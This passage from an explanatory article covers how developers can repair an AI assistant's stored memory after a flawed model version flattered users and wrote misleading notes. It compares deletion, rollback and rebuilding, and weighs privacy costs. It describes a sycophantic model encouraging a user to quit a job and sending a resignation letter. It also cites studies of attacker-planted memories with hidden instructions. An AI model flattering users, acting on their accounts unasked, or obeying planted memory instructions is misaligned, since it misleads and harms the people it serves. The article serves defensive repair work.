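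Anthropic has a similar feature for businesses that build agents. According to its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can return to an earlier version. A business that also records which model ran each session could find every memory a flawed model version wrote. The help pages for the companies' consumer chat apps don't describe anything as precise.

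### Stored facts, workflows and outside effects

Rollback is rare in research on agent memory. The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, and only 27 had any rollback mechanism.

The figure of 27 is approximate. When a second person classified part of the collection, the two classifiers agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as involving rollback. But the surveyors searched specifically for work on rollback, so they are unlikely to have missed enough to explain a tenfold gap.

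Ding and colleagues also point out that the 27 works cover three different operations. Suppose a flattering assistant with access to a user's email and accounts encourages the user to leave a job and start a company:

- Reversing a stored fact means removing the note that the user is a gifted entrepreneur.
- Reversing a workflow means undoing a task that is partly complete, such as canceling a half-finished company registration.
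- Reversing an outside effect means taking back something that has already happened, such as a resignation letter the assistant sent.

ChronoMem and Google's memory revisions reverse only changes to stored facts, not actions the assistant has taken. Restoring the memory could even make it harder to deal with the effects of a letter the assistant sent, because the assistant might no longer have a record of sending it. A developer that restores an older memory store should therefore keep a separate log of the assistant's actions.

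### Three policies for notes from the flawed period

The novelist in the earlier example used an app that ran the flattering model-june from June 1 to 4, and learned of the fault on June 20. Suppose the app had 40 notes on May 31. Model-june added 6 notes, 2 of them flattering, and rewrote 4 old ones, making 1 of them flattering. Model versions without the fault have since added 10 good notes, so the app now has 56.

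| Policy | Notes left | Good material lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every note that model-june wrote or rewrote | 46 | 4 new notes, 3 updated notes, and the old fact behind the flattering rewrite |
| Restore the store of May 31 | 40 | 4 new notes, 3 updates, and all 10 notes from after June 4 |
| Rebuild the store from the chats | Depends on the model that rebuilds it | Notes whose chats are gone, edits made by hand, and whatever the new writer leaves out |

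The first two policies both remove all three flattering notes, but they also cause a serious loss of other notes. Restoring the old store loses more than deletion does here, because it discards the notes from the 16 days the novelist has used the app since the fault ended. If the developer had acted on June 5, there would have been no later notes to lose.

#### Deleting notes

Deletion is the simplest policy, but it's hard to confine to the bad notes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, compared repair methods on 150 tasks in which a faulty memory had already spoiled an agent's answer:

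| Method | Answers corrected | Good memories kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 0% |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 78.9% |
| Delete only faulty memories and redo the steps that depended on them | 85.3% | 100% |

The targeted method did best, but 26.6% of the answers it had corrected went wrong again when the researchers repeated the user's last request with the repaired memory. The method also started with a list of the faulty memories, and finding them would be much of the work after an update that made a model flatter its users.

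When agents repaired their memory in *MemSecBench* (2026), which covers memories planted by attackers, they removed the bad memory in 86.3% of cases but preserved the required good ones in only 62.5%. They did both in about 56% of cases.

Some notes can't be sorted into good and bad because they mix the two. A flattering version of the model might write "Gifted novelist with a peanut allergy", and deleting that note would also delete the allergy. The tests in *memorywire* (2026) included instructions that an attacker had hidden inside true memories. Of the seven procedures tested, deleting by recorded source worked best overall, but no automatic procedure could remove the hidden instructions without destroying the true memories. The software sets such entries aside for a person to review, which would be practical for one business but not for millions of chat users.

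Deleting a note also leaves in place anything that later versions wrote based on it. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, studied summaries, saved results and procedures that agents had built from earlier records. When the original record was deleted, corrected or out of date, six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected material available. Their method first withdraws all of this material, which works only if the system has a complete record of what came from what, and then rebuilds what it can. After deletions, even attempting every possible repair replaced only 24.6% of the candidates for repair on one benchmark and 5.5% on another.

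#### Restoring or rebuilding

A developer that keeps past versions of each note can do better than restoring the whole store. It could return the 4 rewritten notes to their May 31 wording, delete the 6 new ones and keep the 10 written after June 4. The novelist would have 50 notes and would lose only 4 new facts and 3 updates. A sound model could then recover those by rereading the chats from those four days.

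The developer could keep model-june's praise out of the new notes by showing the sound model only the user's messages. Bensal and colleagues found that leaving out the assistant's messages can also remove its corrections, but a flattering version would have made few. The user's mistaken beliefs would remain either way.

Rebuilding the entire store makes more sense if the flawed version ran for months or rewrote most of the notes. It lets the new writer start over, but it puts every old fact at risk. Qwen failed to reach the 90% target on 14 of 48 histories, even though the researchers had kept each history in full. Users who have deleted old chats but kept the notes from them would lose those notes.

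### What it costs to keep the history

Full chat histories reveal much more than notes. A note might record that a user takes medication for depression, while the chats it came from could include the user's fears, relatives' names and details of the worst week of the illness. Goyal and Ray recommend keeping an encrypted copy of the histories where policy allows, with limited access and a deletion schedule.

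When a chat app already stores its users' conversations, rebuilding notes from them adds little privacy risk. The risk becomes serious if the developer secretly keeps chats that users have deleted, in case it needs them for a repair. The developer would then be breaking its promise of deletion to every user in order to prepare for a fault that may never occur.

Old copies of the notes raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If the novelist deleted a note on June 10 about a divorce, restoring the May 31 store would bring it back. Rebuilding could also bring it back if the original chat still existed. The developer would need to keep a list of what each user has deleted and apply it after every repair. That list could also reveal something private unless it contained only identifiers.

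Ding and colleagues describe this as a direct conflict, because a history that nobody can alter is good for audits but makes it impossible to honor a request to erase something. Providers can compromise. Google's 48-hour limit leaves little time to recover from a mistake but also makes deleted memories disappear soon. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists a command for redacting an old version, so a developer can remove private content from the history and keep the rest.
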